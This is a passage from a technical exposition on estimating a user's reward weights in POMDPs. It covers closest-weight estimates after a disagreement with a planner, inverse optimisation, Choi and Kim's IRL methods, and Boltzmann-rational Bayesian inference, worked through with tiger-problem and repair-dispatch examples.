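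The planner's recommendation may also be wrong, since Kraske and colleagues describe its algorithm as sub-optimal and approximate. Repairer 2 alone has a 0.9 chance of fixing site 1, where the penalty is 250, so adding repairer 1 can reduce the expected penalty by at most 25. If the customer at site 2 is in, repairer 1 would have at least a 0.8 chance of preventing a penalty of 125 there, an expected reduction of at least 100. Sending both repairers to site 1 could still be right if the penalty there is imminent and site 2 can wait another step. But nobody observes when a fault began, so the dispatcher's and the planner's estimates of how urgent each site is could easily differ.

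If the recommendation was simply a mistake, a user with exactly the planner's weights would also have objected. With accurate action values, the user's action would then be at least as good as the planner's under those weights, and the estimate would stay where it started. The estimate moved to 0.680 because the planner's action had the higher estimated value, but the estimated values also came from an approximate solver, so the recommendation may still have been a mistake.

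### Why only one weight changed

The L1 distance tends to produce estimates like this one, in which only one weight changes. With fixed follow-up plans, the user's preference has the form k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … ≥ 0, where each coefficient k combines the planner's reward for an outcome with the difference in how much of that outcome the two plans produce. At the planner's weights, the left side falls below zero by some gap. Changing a weight by one unit closes the gap by at most the absolute value of its coefficient, so the smallest total change is made entirely to the weight whose coefficient is largest in absolute value. In the tiger problem, the gap is 10.475 and the coefficients are 1 for listening, 1.275 for gold and −12.75 for the tiger. Closing the gap with one weight alone would take a change of 10.475 for listening, 8.22 for gold or 0.82 for the tiger. The L1 estimate therefore changes only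 the tiger's weight, to w_T = 0.178.

Tuenter (2000), in *Minimum L1-Distance Projection onto the Boundary of a Convex Set*, proves more generally that one of the shortest L1 paths from any point inside a convex set to its boundary changes a single coordinate. Here, the set is the region where the planner's action is better. It is a half-space when the follow-up plans are fixed, but it may not be convex when they can change.

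More than one weight can also change if the first reaches zero before the gap closes, or if the user has disagreed more than once. In the tiger problem, the user disagreed twice, opening a door at belief 0.85 and walking away at belief 0.5. The closest weights that satisfy both constraints are w_L = 1, w_G = 0.31 and w_T = 0.11. Changing only the listening weight would also explain both choices, but that weight would have to rise to 11.48, a distance of 10.48 instead of 1.58.

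The repair estimate fits this pattern. Site 1 has the largest penalty, and the proposed action takes a repairer away from it. Both actions send out both repairers, so the wages at that step are equal and the wage weights have little effect. The other weights differ slightly from 1, probably because of noise from the search or the value estimates.

The estimate depends on the measure of distance. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one weight. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) quotes a formula due to Melachrinoudis that covers the whole family of Lp distances. Under L2, each weight changes in proportion to its coefficient, while under L∞, all weights with non-zero coefficients change by the same amount.

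| Distance | w_L (listening) | w_G (gold) | w_T (tiger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 0.178 |
| L2 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| L∞ | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.30 |

All three estimates lie on the same boundary, so the observed choice gives no reason to prefer one to another. The L1 estimate is easier to put into words because it changes one weight instead of making small changes to all of them, but that is not evidence that the user sees that weight differently from the planner.

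### The answer depends on the units

Suppose an analyst estimates the sizes of the rewards directly instead of multipliers on them. The planner's values are then c = 1 for listening, g = 10 for gold and t = 100 for the tiger, and the same preference becomes

c + 0.1275 g − 0.1275 t ≥ 0

Listening now has the largest coefficient, so the L1 estimate raises the listening cost from 1 to 11.5 and leaves the other two weights unchanged. The earlier estimate implied that the user hardly minded the tiger, while this one implies that the user hates waiting, even though the planner, the belief and the choice are the same. The L2 estimate changes in a similar way, to a listening cost of 11.1, a gold reward of 11.3 and a tiger penalty of 98.7.

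Even multipliers can give more than one answer. Because their overall scale is arbitrary, the analyst may fix any one of them at 1. Fixing the listening weight does not change the L1 estimate. Fixing the tiger weight leaves only gold and listening free to change. Gold has the larger coefficient, so its multiplier rises to 9.22. Each of the three single-change explanations for this choice can therefore be the "closest" one.

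The same thing happens with the search robot in the later work by Kraske and colleagues. In the first case, either a lower value for finding the person or a higher value for the marked cell could explain the user's path on its own. Minimizing the L1 distance selects the lower value for finding the person when the weights are measured as multipliers, and the higher value for the marked cell when they are measured in reward points.

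Multipliers are a reasonable default because they treat a 10% change in a wage and a 10% change in a large penalty as equally surprising. Reward points treat a one-point change as equally surprising everywhere, which makes it too easy to multiply a small penalty by ten. However, multipliers favour explanations in which the user cares too little about something, because ignoring an outcome entirely is a distance of only 1 from the planner's weight, the same as caring about it twice as much. Measuring changes in the logarithm of each weight would treat halving and doubling alike.

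An analyst who knows where users tend to differ can instead give each weight its own penalty per unit of change. Tuenter shows that the single-coordinate result also holds for this weighted L1 distance. Working in multipliers is a special case, in which the penalty per reward point of change is one divided by the planner's reward for that outcome. Any choice of units therefore includes an assumption about which differences between people are likely, and with only one disagreement, that assumption determines which weight changes.

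### The same calculation in inverse optimisation

Operations researchers had studied almost the same problem, which they call inverse optimisation. Ahuja and Orlin (1998), in *Inverse Optimization, Part I*, start with an optimisation problem and a solution that may not be optimal, and look for the smallest change to the costs that would make the solution optimal. They mention applying this to problems with several weighted objectives, to find how little the weights must change for a proposed solution to be best. For linear problems, they show that minimising the change under the L1 or L∞ norm is itself a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

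Inverse optimisation differs from the repair problem in two ways. It requires the proposed solution to be at least as good as every alternative, while Kraske and colleagues compare the user's action only with the planner's. It also requires a complete solution, while a user who names one action has supplied only the start of one. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, review a variant for incomplete solutions called partial inverse optimisation, which looks for the smallest change that makes some completion of the known part optimal. They also describe an inverse method for MDPs that starts from a complete policy, and remark that inverse optimisation and IRL have developed in parallel with little exchange of ideas.

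Their survey separates two uses of these methods, design and estimation. In a design problem, someone chooses new costs. Ahuja and Orlin give the example of road tolls that lead drivers to take the routes that are best for traffic as a whole. The L1 solution minimizes the total toll, and the L∞ solution minimizes the highest toll on any road. Both are sensible aims, and both quantities are measured in money. In an estimation problem, the costs or weights already exist and the analyst tries to discover them. The smallest change is then a good estimate only if the starting point was a good guess, so Chan and colleagues interpret the starting values as a prior belief or estimate. In the repair problem, choosing the closest weights means guessing, before seeing any disagreement, that the dispatcher's priorities are close to the software's.

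The calculation can also be useful without any such guess. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a decision to change. Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, imagine regional officials who ask why they did not get a disaster relief depot. The answer might be that their region would have got one if its population were 5% higher and transport to another region 3% faster. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (2024) credits Korikov and Beck with connecting such explanations to inverse optimisation in 2021, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (2025) applies them to cases where the computed solution differs from what a user expected.

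Under this reading, the estimate in the repair example means that the software would rate the two actions equally if the penalty at site 1 were 170 instead of 250. If the value estimates are accurate, this is true whatever the dispatcher thinks. The sentence that Kraske and colleagues propose is about the dispatcher's own priorities and needs much more evidence.

### What the boundary leaves out

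The closest feasible point lies on the boundary, so the estimate describes a user who is indifferent between the two actions, but users who object to a recommendation usually have a definite preference. If only the tiger weight differs from the planner's, a user with w_T = 0.15 and a user with w_T = 0 both open the door at belief 0.85, and the estimate for both is 0.178. From this choice, we can infer only that w_T is at most 0.178. If every value from 0 to 0.178 is equally likely, the average is 0.089, half the estimate.

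When the method's assumptions hold, it can understate how far the user's weights are from the planner's but not overstate it, at least in the chosen measure of distance. This is because the user's true weights are somewhere in the feasible region, and the estimate is the point in that region closest to the planner's weights. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may be poor when the user's weights are far from the planner's. The dispatcher in their example could therefore give site 1 much less than 70% of the weight the software gives it. If that penalty is the only source of disagreement, "at most 70%" would be a more accurate message.

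Engelhardt and colleagues call a counterfactual weak if at least one of the best solutions is of the kind the user wanted, and strong if all of them are. An estimate on the boundary can be weak at best, because the planner's action is as good there as the user's. It may not even be weak, since the method compares only those two actions and another may be better than both. In the tiger problem, raising the listening cost alone still leaves opening the door worse than walking away, so a planner using these weights would neither listen nor open the door. Also requiring opening the door to beat walking away changes the L1 estimate in reward points to a listening cost of 10.5 and a gold reward of 17.6.

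### How errors in the values move the boundary

The boundary's position depends on action values that DESPOT estimates from a limited number of scenarios. An error in the difference between the two actions' values moves a single-weight estimate by roughly that error divided by the weight's coefficient, so the estimate is less reliable when the actions differ less on the outcome being weighted. In the tiger problem, an error of one reward point moves the estimate of w_T by about 0.08, but it would move an estimate of w_L by 1.

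Rare, large penalties increase the sampling error. The estimate of w_T depends heavily on how many scenarios contain both a contradictory second sound and a tiger behind the door the user opens. On average these make up 12.75% of scenarios, or about 64 out of 500. If both plans run through the same 500 scenarios, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.025 around 0.178. With 100 scenarios the standard deviation is nearly 0.06. The error bound that Ye and colleagues prove for DESPOT also shrinks as the number of scenarios grows, and it increases with the largest possible reward and the size of the plan.

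DESPOT also focuses on finding the best action, while the constraint needs accurate values for two particular actions. Its search follows the branches with the highest upper bounds and may leave a less promising action with only a rough estimate. Near the boundary the two actions are almost equally good, and this makes it easier to estimate both accurately, unless a third action is better than both and receives most of the search.

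The cross-entropy method is likely to pull the estimate further towards the planner's weights when it tests each candidate on fresh random scenarios. Some weights just short of the boundary will seem to satisfy the constraint by luck, and they are likely to end up among the elite samples because they are closer to the planner's weights than any point on the boundary. Kroese suggests larger samples for noisy problems like this one, but notes that little theory exists on whether the method converges in such cases. Using the same scenarios for every candidate would remove this source of luck. The boundary would still be slightly out of place, but rerunning the procedure with new sets of scenarios would show how much the estimate varies.

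## Estimating weights from whole policies and long records

After a single disagreement, the choice of units can decide which weight the estimate changes. A longer record leaves less to that choice. Suppose the learner watches the user at the two doors through many complete episodes, and the user always listens once and then opens the door opposite the sound. As before, an episode ends when the user opens a door or walks away, there is no discounting, and c, g and t are the sizes of the listening cost, the gold reward and the tiger penalty. If this policy is the best one under the user's weights, three conditions must hold:

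- 0.85 g − 0.15 t ≥ c, or the user would walk away at once;
- g + t ≥ 2.86 c, or the user would open a door without listening;
- g + t ≤ 14.06 c, or the user would wait until one side led by two sounds.

No other plan narrows the range further. The reward for the gold must be between 1.4 and 14.1 times the penalty for one listen. The tiger penalty can be at most 11 times the listening penalty, compared with 100 times for the planner.

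Of the three simple explanations for the disagreement at belief 0.85, only the low tiger penalty remains. The first listen rules out a user who hated waiting, because that user would have walked away at the start. The user and the planner agree on that listen, so a log of a user's decisions should include approvals as well as objections, although an approval given without thought is not evidence of anything. The weights closest to the planner's by L1 distance still depend on the units. Measured in multipliers, they lower the tiger penalty from 100 to 4.1, while in reward points they raise the listening cost to 9.1 and the gold to 28.4.

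### Optimality as a set of linear constraints

Choi and Kim turned comparisons of this kind into a general method. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the first works on IRL in POMDPs. The simpler version of the method assumes that the learner knows the expert's whole policy. This can happen in practice, for example, when engineers at a company wrote the rules of a telephone dialogue system by hand but no one wrote down the reward that would justify them.

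Choi and Kim represent the policy as a finite-state controller, which works like a flow chart. Each node names an action, and each observation that can follow leads to a next node. The user above needs three nodes: listen, open the left door, and open the right door. For a fixed controller, the value of starting at node n in state s satisfies

V(n, s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) O(o | s′, a) V(n′, s′)

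where a is the action at node n, n′ is the node that observation o leads to, and the sum runs over s′ and o. These are linear equations, so the value of the controller is linear in the reward. Requiring the expert's controller to do at least as well as another therefore gives one linear constraint on the reward.

There are infinitely many such constraints, so Choi and Kim check only a sample of the beliefs the expert reaches. They also offer three ways to limit the controllers.

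The most direct way is to test one-step deviations. At each node, the learner changes the action and the next nodes in every possible way for a single step, then returns to the expert's controller. With |N| nodes, |A| actions and |Z| observations, this gives |N| · |A| · |N|^|Z| alternatives.

Another way uses the dynamic-programming update, a standard step for improving a POMDP policy. The learner builds each possible new node once, instead of once for every existing node, so there are |A| · |N|^|Z| alternatives. The justification for this step is a theorem that Howard proved for MDPs and Hansen extended to controllers. If a controller is not optimal, the update produces one that is at least as good at every belief and better at some.

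The number of observations is still in the exponent. Choi and Kim remove it with the witness theorem of Kaelbling and colleagues. According to this theorem, if a collection of useful plans that begin with the same action is incomplete, the learner can find an improvement by changing what follows a single observation in one of those plans. The learner therefore only needs to consider redirecting one arrow of the flow chart at a time, which gives at most |N|² · |Z| alternatives. Actions that the expert never takes still need the full update.

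Choi and Kim compared the three on five standard test problems: the tiger problem, the four-cell corridor, a 5×5 grid in which the agent sees only adjacent walls, Heaven/Hell and Rock Sample. In Heaven/Hell, one of two places gives a reward and the other a penalty, and the agent can find out which is which by first visiting a priest. In Rock Sample, a rover with a noisy sensor decides which of three rocks are worth sampling.

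| Problem | One-step deviations | Dynamic-programming update | Witness theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 375 | 75 | 39 |
| Corridor | 54 | 18 | 12 |
| 5×5 grid | 4,096 | 2,048 | 1,044 |
| Rock Sample | 32,768 | 2,048 | 634 |
| Heaven/Hell | 4.63 × 10¹⁵ | 2.57 × 10¹⁴ | 3,260 |

Heaven/Hell has only 20 states, but its 11 observations make the first two methods infeasible. The method based on the witness theorem took 6.2 seconds.

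Many rewards satisfy the constraints, so the learner still needs a rule for choosing one. Choi and Kim follow Ng and Russell in preferring a wide margin, and subtract a penalty on the size of the rewards so that most of them are zero. Someone who knows the planner's weights could use the L1 distance from those weights instead, which also gives a linear program.

### Rewards that fit the expert and still mislead

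Choi and Kim judge a learned reward by scoring the policy it leads to under the true reward. Comparing the rewards directly would be misleading, as their tiger example showed earlier. The more distant reward in that example still produced the expert's policy, and it is the reward their method learned, apart from a shift that doesn't change the best policy.

By this measure, the method succeeded on four of the five problems. In Rock Sample, the learned reward led to a policy worth 13.42 less than the expert's, out of 21.11. Both policies were optimal under the learned reward, so the solver could return either one. Choi and Kim attribute this gap to the rule used to choose among feasible rewards. In addition, their constraints are necessary but not sufficient for the expert's policy to be optimal, because they leave out larger controllers and beliefs that the expert never reaches.

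Even in the successful cases, the learned reward differs from the true one. In Heaven/Hell, the true reward depends only on reaching heaven or hell, but the learned one gives the agent reward for each step of the expert's route, including the detour to the priest. In the corridor, the expert always moves left from the goal, so the learned reward function gives reward for moving left there but not right, although the true reward is the same for both. Because these rewards describe the expert's habits, they would presumably keep sending the agent to the priest's old cell if someone moved the priest, which defeats the main purpose of learning a reward instead of copying the policy. The learner here could set a separate reward for every state and action. A short list of features, such as the five in the repair problem, leaves much less room for this error.

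### Learning from recorded behaviour

Usually nobody has the expert's flow chart, only a record of actions and observations. After rebuilding the expert's beliefs from this record, the learner averages the discounted features over the M recorded trajectories:

μ_E = (1/M) Σₘ Σₜ γᵗ f(bₜ, aₜ)

Choi and Kim give three methods for this case, all of which follow the same loop:

1. Guess a set of weights w.
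2. Solve the POMDP for the best policy π under w, and calculate its feature expectations μ_π.
3. Compare them with μ_E, and stop if they are close enough.
4. Otherwise add π to a list, choose new weights that favour the expert over the policies on the list, and return to step 2.

Each policy on the list gives the condition w · (μ_E − μ_π) ≥ 0. The inequality from a single disagreement has the same form, with the user's proposed action in place of the expert's record and the planner's recommendation in place of the solver's policy. The three methods differ in how they choose the new weights.

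The margin-between-values method adds up the expert's lead over each policy on the list, at every belief in the record, and picks the weights that maximise the total. A negative lead counts double. The margin-between-feature-expectations method picks weights of length at most 1 that maximise the expert's smallest lead. The projection method approximates this with less computation. It keeps a running point μ̄, moves it along the line towards the newest policy's feature expectations to the point closest to μ_E, and uses μ_E − μ̄ as the new weights.

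The last two methods adapt work by Abbeel and Ng on MDPs and rest on a simple bound. For any weights w of length at most 1,

|w · μ_E − w · μ_π| ≤ ‖μ_E − μ_π‖₂

A policy that nearly matches the expert's features therefore does nearly as well as the expert, whatever the true weights are. This is useful for imitation but a problem for someone who wants the weights themselves, because the loop can stop successfully without having found them.

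In the tiger problem, for example, a user who listens once and then opens a door has feature expectations μ_E = (1, 0.85, 0.15) for listens, gold and tiger. Suppose the projection method starts from the planner's weights, (−1, 10, −100). Without discounting, the best policy under these weights is to listen until one side leads by three sounds and then open a door, which has feature expectations (4.24, 0.995, 0.005). Subtracting these from the user's gives the next weights, (−3.24, −0.14, 0.14). These weights penalize listening far too heavily, and they make walking away and opening a door at random equally good, so the solver may return either.

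If the solver returns the random door, the next weights are in the proportions −1 for a listen, 4.29 for the gold and −4.29 for the tiger. The best policy under these weights is the user's own, and the loop stops. If the solver returns walking away, the loop also stops one round later with the user's policy, but the proportions are −1, 4.26 and +1.08. Both sets of weights reproduce the record exactly, so the record alone cannot rule out the second, which gives meeting the tiger a small positive reward. Requiring the tiger's weight to be negative would rule it out.

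### What 2,000 trajectories achieved

For each of the five problems, Choi and Kim sampled 2,000 trajectories from an expert policy. They also varied the features. The most compact set grouped together all states and actions with the same true reward, so the learner already knew which differences mattered. The largest had a separate feature for each state and action. The results for Rock Sample, where the expert's policy is worth 21.11, were:

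| Features | Margin between values | Margin between feature expectations | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, matched to the true reward | 20.84 | 20.05 | 20.38 |
| 17, with some redundant ones | 20.83 | 20.62 | 20.16 |
| 1,024, one per state and action | −26.42 | 17.83 | 19.05 |

The three methods perform similarly with well-chosen features. With 1,024 features, the method based on the margin between values fails badly, and the other two do somewhat worse. That method also fell short on Heaven/Hell when each state had its own feature, reaching 5.70 against the expert's 8.64, although those features can represent the true reward exactly. Choi and Kim suspect that comparing values is the problem, since very wrong weights can still make the difference in value small. Comparing feature expectations avoids this because the comparison does not use the weights.

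The methods also differed in how many trajectories they needed. On the tiger problem, the method based on the margin between feature expectations came close to the expert's performance with the fewest trajectories. The projection method was the worst with only a few trajectories but improved quickly, and the method based on the margin between values needed many. Even this problem, with two states and three actions, requires a longer record than most users would produce by objecting now and then.

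Planning, which means solving the POMDPs in step 2, took about 79% of the running time on average, and the slowest Rock Sample runs lasted almost nine hours. A guessed reward often produces a more complicated best policy than the true reward does, so these POMDPs take longer to solve than usual. The cross-entropy search for a single disagreement has a similar problem.

### A faster solver and a stated task

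Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, keep the loop but use a faster solver. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, their update is

w ← w + η (μ_E − μ_π)

where η is a step size. The update raises the weight of any feature that the expert collects more of than the current policy does. In each round, the policy maximises its reward plus its causal entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each action is given what came before it. Among policies that match the record equally well, this favours the one that assumes least about the expert. According to Djeumou and colleagues, it also copes better with imperfect demonstrations than margin methods do, since those work well only when one reward is clearly better than the rest.

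Their solver looks for a policy that depends only on the latest observation and, if needed, a few memory states, rather than planning over beliefs. The unknowns are the action probabilities and the expected discounted number of visits to each state. Almost everything is linear in these unknowns, but the number of times the policy takes an action is a product of the two. The solver replaces this product with a linear approximation around the current policy, then solves the resulting linear program while limiting how far the policy can move. It then recalculates the visits exactly and keeps the new policy only if it is better. The result is a local optimum, so a better policy may exist.

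Djeumou and colleagues compared the solver with SARSOP, an established program that plans over beliefs. On a pursuit problem, raising the number of possible transitions from 5,021 to 7,041 increased SARSOP's time from 14 to 81 seconds and the new solver's from 10 to 13. On another problem, with 36,361 states, SARSOP found no policy within an hour, while the new solver found a good one. SARSOP was better on small problems. In a maze with 17 states, it reached a value of 47.83 in a quarter of a second, while the new solver reached 39.24 without memory and 46.32 with ten memory states. These timings are for solving one POMDP with a known reward. The inverse problem requires a solution in every round, so an hour per solution is a long time.

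The other change is to give the learner information about the task. The analyst writes a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen, and every policy has to meet it with a given probability. In the maze, the requirement was to avoid the traps with probability at least 0.9. Without it, a learned policy with no memory performed 57% worse when the expert could see the true state than when the expert had the learner's limited view. For a policy with some memory, the loss was 18%. With the requirement, there was almost no loss.

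Requirements improve the policy, but they can make the weights harder to interpret. In a simulation, Djeumou and colleagues had a ground robot learn from ten drives by a human operator who preferred roads to grass and grass to gravel, but often crossed gravel. They required the robot to stay off gravel until it reached its goal, with probability at least 0.9, and it avoided gravel that a robot without the requirement drove over. But if the operator's drives cross more gravel than the requirement allows, the update above will keep raising gravel's weight, since no permitted policy can match them. The robot then drives well under a weight that misrepresents the operator's preference. A dispatch firm with a rule that no customer may wait more than three days would have the same problem, because the rule would explain some of the dispatcher's choices and the weights would reflect only the rest.

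### Learning without solving a POMDP

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy avoid planning altogether for Bayesian stopping problems. In these problems, a person gathers observations about a fixed hidden state, then ends the task by choosing a final action, as when a doctor orders tests before making a diagnosis. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's method extends revealed preference, the branch of economics that tests whether a set of choices could have come from someone maximising a fixed utility.

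The analyst has to observe the same person in at least two environments that have different consequences for the final action but the same quality and cost of observations. In each environment, the analyst knows the true state and the final action over many trials, but not what the person observed.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* sets out two conditions that the user's choices must meet. The first is that, across all the cases in which the user chose a given final action, no other action would have been better on average. If the user opened the right-hand door 100 times and the tiger was behind the left-hand one in 85 of them, then 85 g ≥ 15 t, because otherwise walking away would have been better. The calculation doesn't require knowing how accurate the sounds are, because the record already shows how often the user was right.

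The second condition concerns how much information the person gathers. In each environment, their way of gathering it must be at least as good as the way they used in any other. Imagine two houses with tigers, in which listening costs 1. In house A, the user listens once on average and finds the gold 85% of the time. In house B, the user listens 2.685 times on average and finds it 96.98% of the time. Let s be g + t, the difference between opening the right and the wrong door. Then

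house A: 0.85 s_A − 1 ≥ 0.9698 s_A − 2.685, so s_A ≤ 14.06
house B: 0.9698 s_B − 2.685 ≥ 0.85 s_B − 1, so s_B ≥ 14.06

This is the same limit of 14.06 that came from comparing complete plans at the start of the section, and calculating it took only two success rates and two averages. The average number of listens is extra data, which the monograph assumes the analyst has when the person is choosing between two hypotheses. In the general version, the cost of gathering information is another unknown.

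The conditions are linear, so a computer can check them quickly. For ten environments, two states and three final actions, there are 150 inequalities in 70 unknowns. Solving a POMDP, however, is PSPACE-hard, and computer scientists believe no algorithm can solve such problems quickly in general. If no costs satisfy the inequalities, the analyst can conclude that the person was not choosing optimally, whereas ordinary IRL assumes that they were. With limited data, a violation may also be due to chance, so Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy bound the probability of a false alarm. They also estimated the costs of wrong decisions in a hypothesis-testing example, with up to 95% accuracy.

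In return, the method is less precise. It compares the person only with their own behaviour in other environments, so a few environments can leave a wide range of possible costs. If the cost of errors and the cost of information are both unknown, almost any values pass the test unless the analyst requires the person's choices to beat the alternatives by a definite margin. The repair problem also falls outside this class, since faults develop over time and each dispatch changes what happens next. A dispatcher who questions a customer before deciding which specialist to send is a closer fit, provided someone later records the actual fault.

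A more recent approach works for POMDPs in general and uses a different kind of data. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026), people choose the better of two recorded trajectories. The learner calculates the features of each trajectory by updating its belief along the recording, so it can estimate the weights without searching for a best policy. It also learns the POMDP model from data, and Zolnouri and Cayci prove an error bound that separates the effect of an inaccurate model from the effect of too few comparisons. Choosing between two trajectories is much like objecting to a recommendation, except that both trajectories are complete, so there is no need to guess how the user would have continued.

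## Allowing for mistakes: probabilities over the user's weights

Treating each choice as an inequality assumes that the user always chose the better action by their own weights. If the user slips once, the resulting inequality rules out their true weights, and later choices cannot restore them. For the user who opened the door at a belief of 0.85 but asked for another sound at 0.97, the only feasible weights were zero. But someone with exactly the planner's weights could have made both choices if they were impatient just once. Longer records contain more slips, so with hard constraints more data can make the estimate worse.

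The usual way to allow for mistakes is to give every action a nonzero probability, with good actions likely and bad ones unlikely. One odd choice then lowers the probability of some weights without eliminating them.

### The Boltzmann-rational user

A Boltzmann-rational user chooses action a at belief b with probability

P(a | b, w) = exp(β Q_w(b, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q_w(b, a′))

The number β sets how reliably the user picks the better action. At β = 0 the user chooses at random, and at high β the user almost always chooses the best action. For a given β, the choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the actions' values. With β = 0.2, a user choosing between two actions picks the better one 55% of the time if their values differ by one reward point and 88% of the time if they differ by ten. With β = 1, these figures are 73% and 99.995%. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality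 Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) points out that several research groups arrived at this rule for different reasons.

Bayes' rule then turns a record D of choices into a probability distribution over the weights:

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) · Πₜ P(aₜ | bₜ, w)

The prior p(w) describes the analyst's beliefs about the weights before seeing any choices, and the posterior p(w | D) describes what those beliefs should be afterwards. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced this approach for MDPs. The full probability of a record also depends on how the world responded to each action, but *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) explains that those factors cancel from the posterior because they are the same for every candidate reward. In a POMDP, the observation probabilities cancel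 too, provided the analyst knows T and O.

Suppose the user at the two doors is one of two people. The first has the planner's weights, (1, 1, 1). The second has the same weights except that they care a tenth as much about the tiger (w_T = 0.1). Before the disagreement, the analyst gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. If listening is followed by the planner's fixed plan, then for the first person, opening the door at a belief of 0.85 is worth 10.475 points less than listening, and for the second it is worth 1 point more. The analyst considers only these two actions, and the user opens the door.

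| β | Probability of opening, planner's weights | Probability of opening, w_T = 0.1 | Posterior for w_T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.73 | 0.9997 |

With β = 0.2 the user probably has the planner's weights and made a mistake. With β = 1 the analyst is almost certain that the user cares less about the tiger. The choice, the prior and the candidates are the same in both cases, so what the analyst can infer from one disagreement depends largely on the assumed rationality. Most of the change comes from the second column, because β affects how likely the choice is from someone with the planner's weights. It has little effect for a user with w_T = 0.1, who finds the two actions nearly equal.

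Repeating a choice now adds information, which it did not with inequalities. If β = 0.2 and the user opens the door three times at the same belief, the posterior for w_T = 0.1 is 0.36 after the first opening, 0.74 after the second and 0.93 after the third. This assumes that the mistakes are independent. A user who has misread the instructions will make the same mistake three times, and the analyst will wrongly treat it as three pieces of evidence. Approvals are also evidence, though weaker here. Each time the user accepts the recommendation to listen, the odds on w_T = 0.1 roughly halve, whereas each opening multiplies them by five.

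Allowing for mistakes also lets the analyst interpret the incompatible pair of choices, opening at 0.85 and listening at 0.97. If β = 0.2, the posterior for w_T = 0.1 after both choices is 0.30, so the opening was probably the mistake. If β = 1, the posterior is 0.998, so the mistake was probably the listening.

### Where β comes from

β is measured per reward point, so a value that suits one task may be absurd in another. A user with β = 1 in the repair problem, where penalties run to 250, would choose the worse of two actions 25 points apart about once in 72 billion decisions.

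Choices alone cannot separate β from the scale of the weights, because the two always appear multiplied together. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a careful person with little at stake behaves exactly like a careless person with a lot at stake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that β cannot be identified without a calibration reward, meaning a task in which the analyst already knows what the person is trying to achieve.

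Ghosal and colleagues tested this kind of calibration. They told people which reward to pursue, recorded their choices, and found the β that made those choices most probable. An analyst could do the same at the two doors by asking the user to play for the planner's stated rewards. If the user then opens the door at 0.85 about 11% of the time, β is about 0.2. In simulated grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues calibrated β with four known reward functions and five pieces of feedback on each. With the calibrated β, the learner inferred new rewards almost as well as with the true β. When the simulated person was very noisy, it did much better than with the common default of 1. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

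They also ran a small study in which seven people gave feedback both by steering through a grid with deliberately slippery controls and by choosing between two finished routes. Fitting β helped when the learner used the steering, but made little difference when it used the route choices, which people made nearly perfectly. So β depends on how the user gives feedback as well as on who the user is. It should probably be lower for a dispatcher who has to come up with an alternative assignment than for one who picks between two.

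Another way to allow for mistakes limits the error from setting β too high. The survey describes a model that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, in which the person follows the Boltzmann rule 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. Someone with the planner's weights then opens the door at least 5% of the time, however large β is. One choice between two actions can therefore multiply the odds by at most 19. In the tiger example with β = 1, the posterior for w_T = 0.1 falls from 0.9997 to 0.61. This seems a more reasonable response to one choice by a person who may have pressed the wrong button.

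### Finding the most probable weights

With more than a few candidates, it is easier to climb towards the best weights than to list them all. The slope of the log-likelihood for one choice is

∇_w log P(a | b, w) = β [∇_w Q_w(b, a) − Σₐ′ P(a′ | b, w) ∇_w Q_w(b, a′)]

If the follow-up plans are fixed, ∇_w Q_w(b, a) is the vector of feature expectations μ(b, a). The formula then raises an outcome's weight if the chosen action produces more of it than the model's average choice does. At the planner's weights with β = 0.2, opening the door gives slopes of 0.18 for listening, 0.23 for gold and −2.27 for the tiger, so the first step mostly lowers the tiger's weight. For complete records, the slope is the difference between the user's feature expectations and the model's, as in the update that Djeumou and colleagues use. Rawat and Rust explain that this is because maximising likelihood under a version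 of the Boltzmann rule gives the same weights as maximising causal entropy while matching the features. The entropy approach goes back to *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). Rawat and Rust report that, when applied to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing.

A single choice gives no maximum-likelihood estimate, because making the weights more extreme always makes the choice more probable. Adding a prior gives a most probable set of weights. Suppose the prior for each multiplier is normal, with a mean of 1, the planner's value, and a standard deviation of 0.5. After one opening, the most probable tiger weight is 0.54 if β = 0.2 and 0.12 if β = 1, and the other two weights rise by less than 0.1. If only the tiger weight changes, the two actions tie at 0.178. The estimate for β = 0.2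 stays well on the planner's side of this boundary because a mistake explains part of the disagreement. When β = 1, the estimate falls below the boundary, since a definite preference makes the choice more probable than indifference does.

The estimate closest to the planner's weights is also a special case of this method. A Laplace prior centred on the planner's weights falls off exponentially with L1 distance from them. If the user never makes mistakes, the most probable weights under this prior are the feasible weights with the smallest L1 distance from the planner's. Rawat and Rust mention a related result by Ramachandran and Amir, who showed that Ng and Russell's wide-margin rule also amounts to finding the most probable reward under a Laplace prior.

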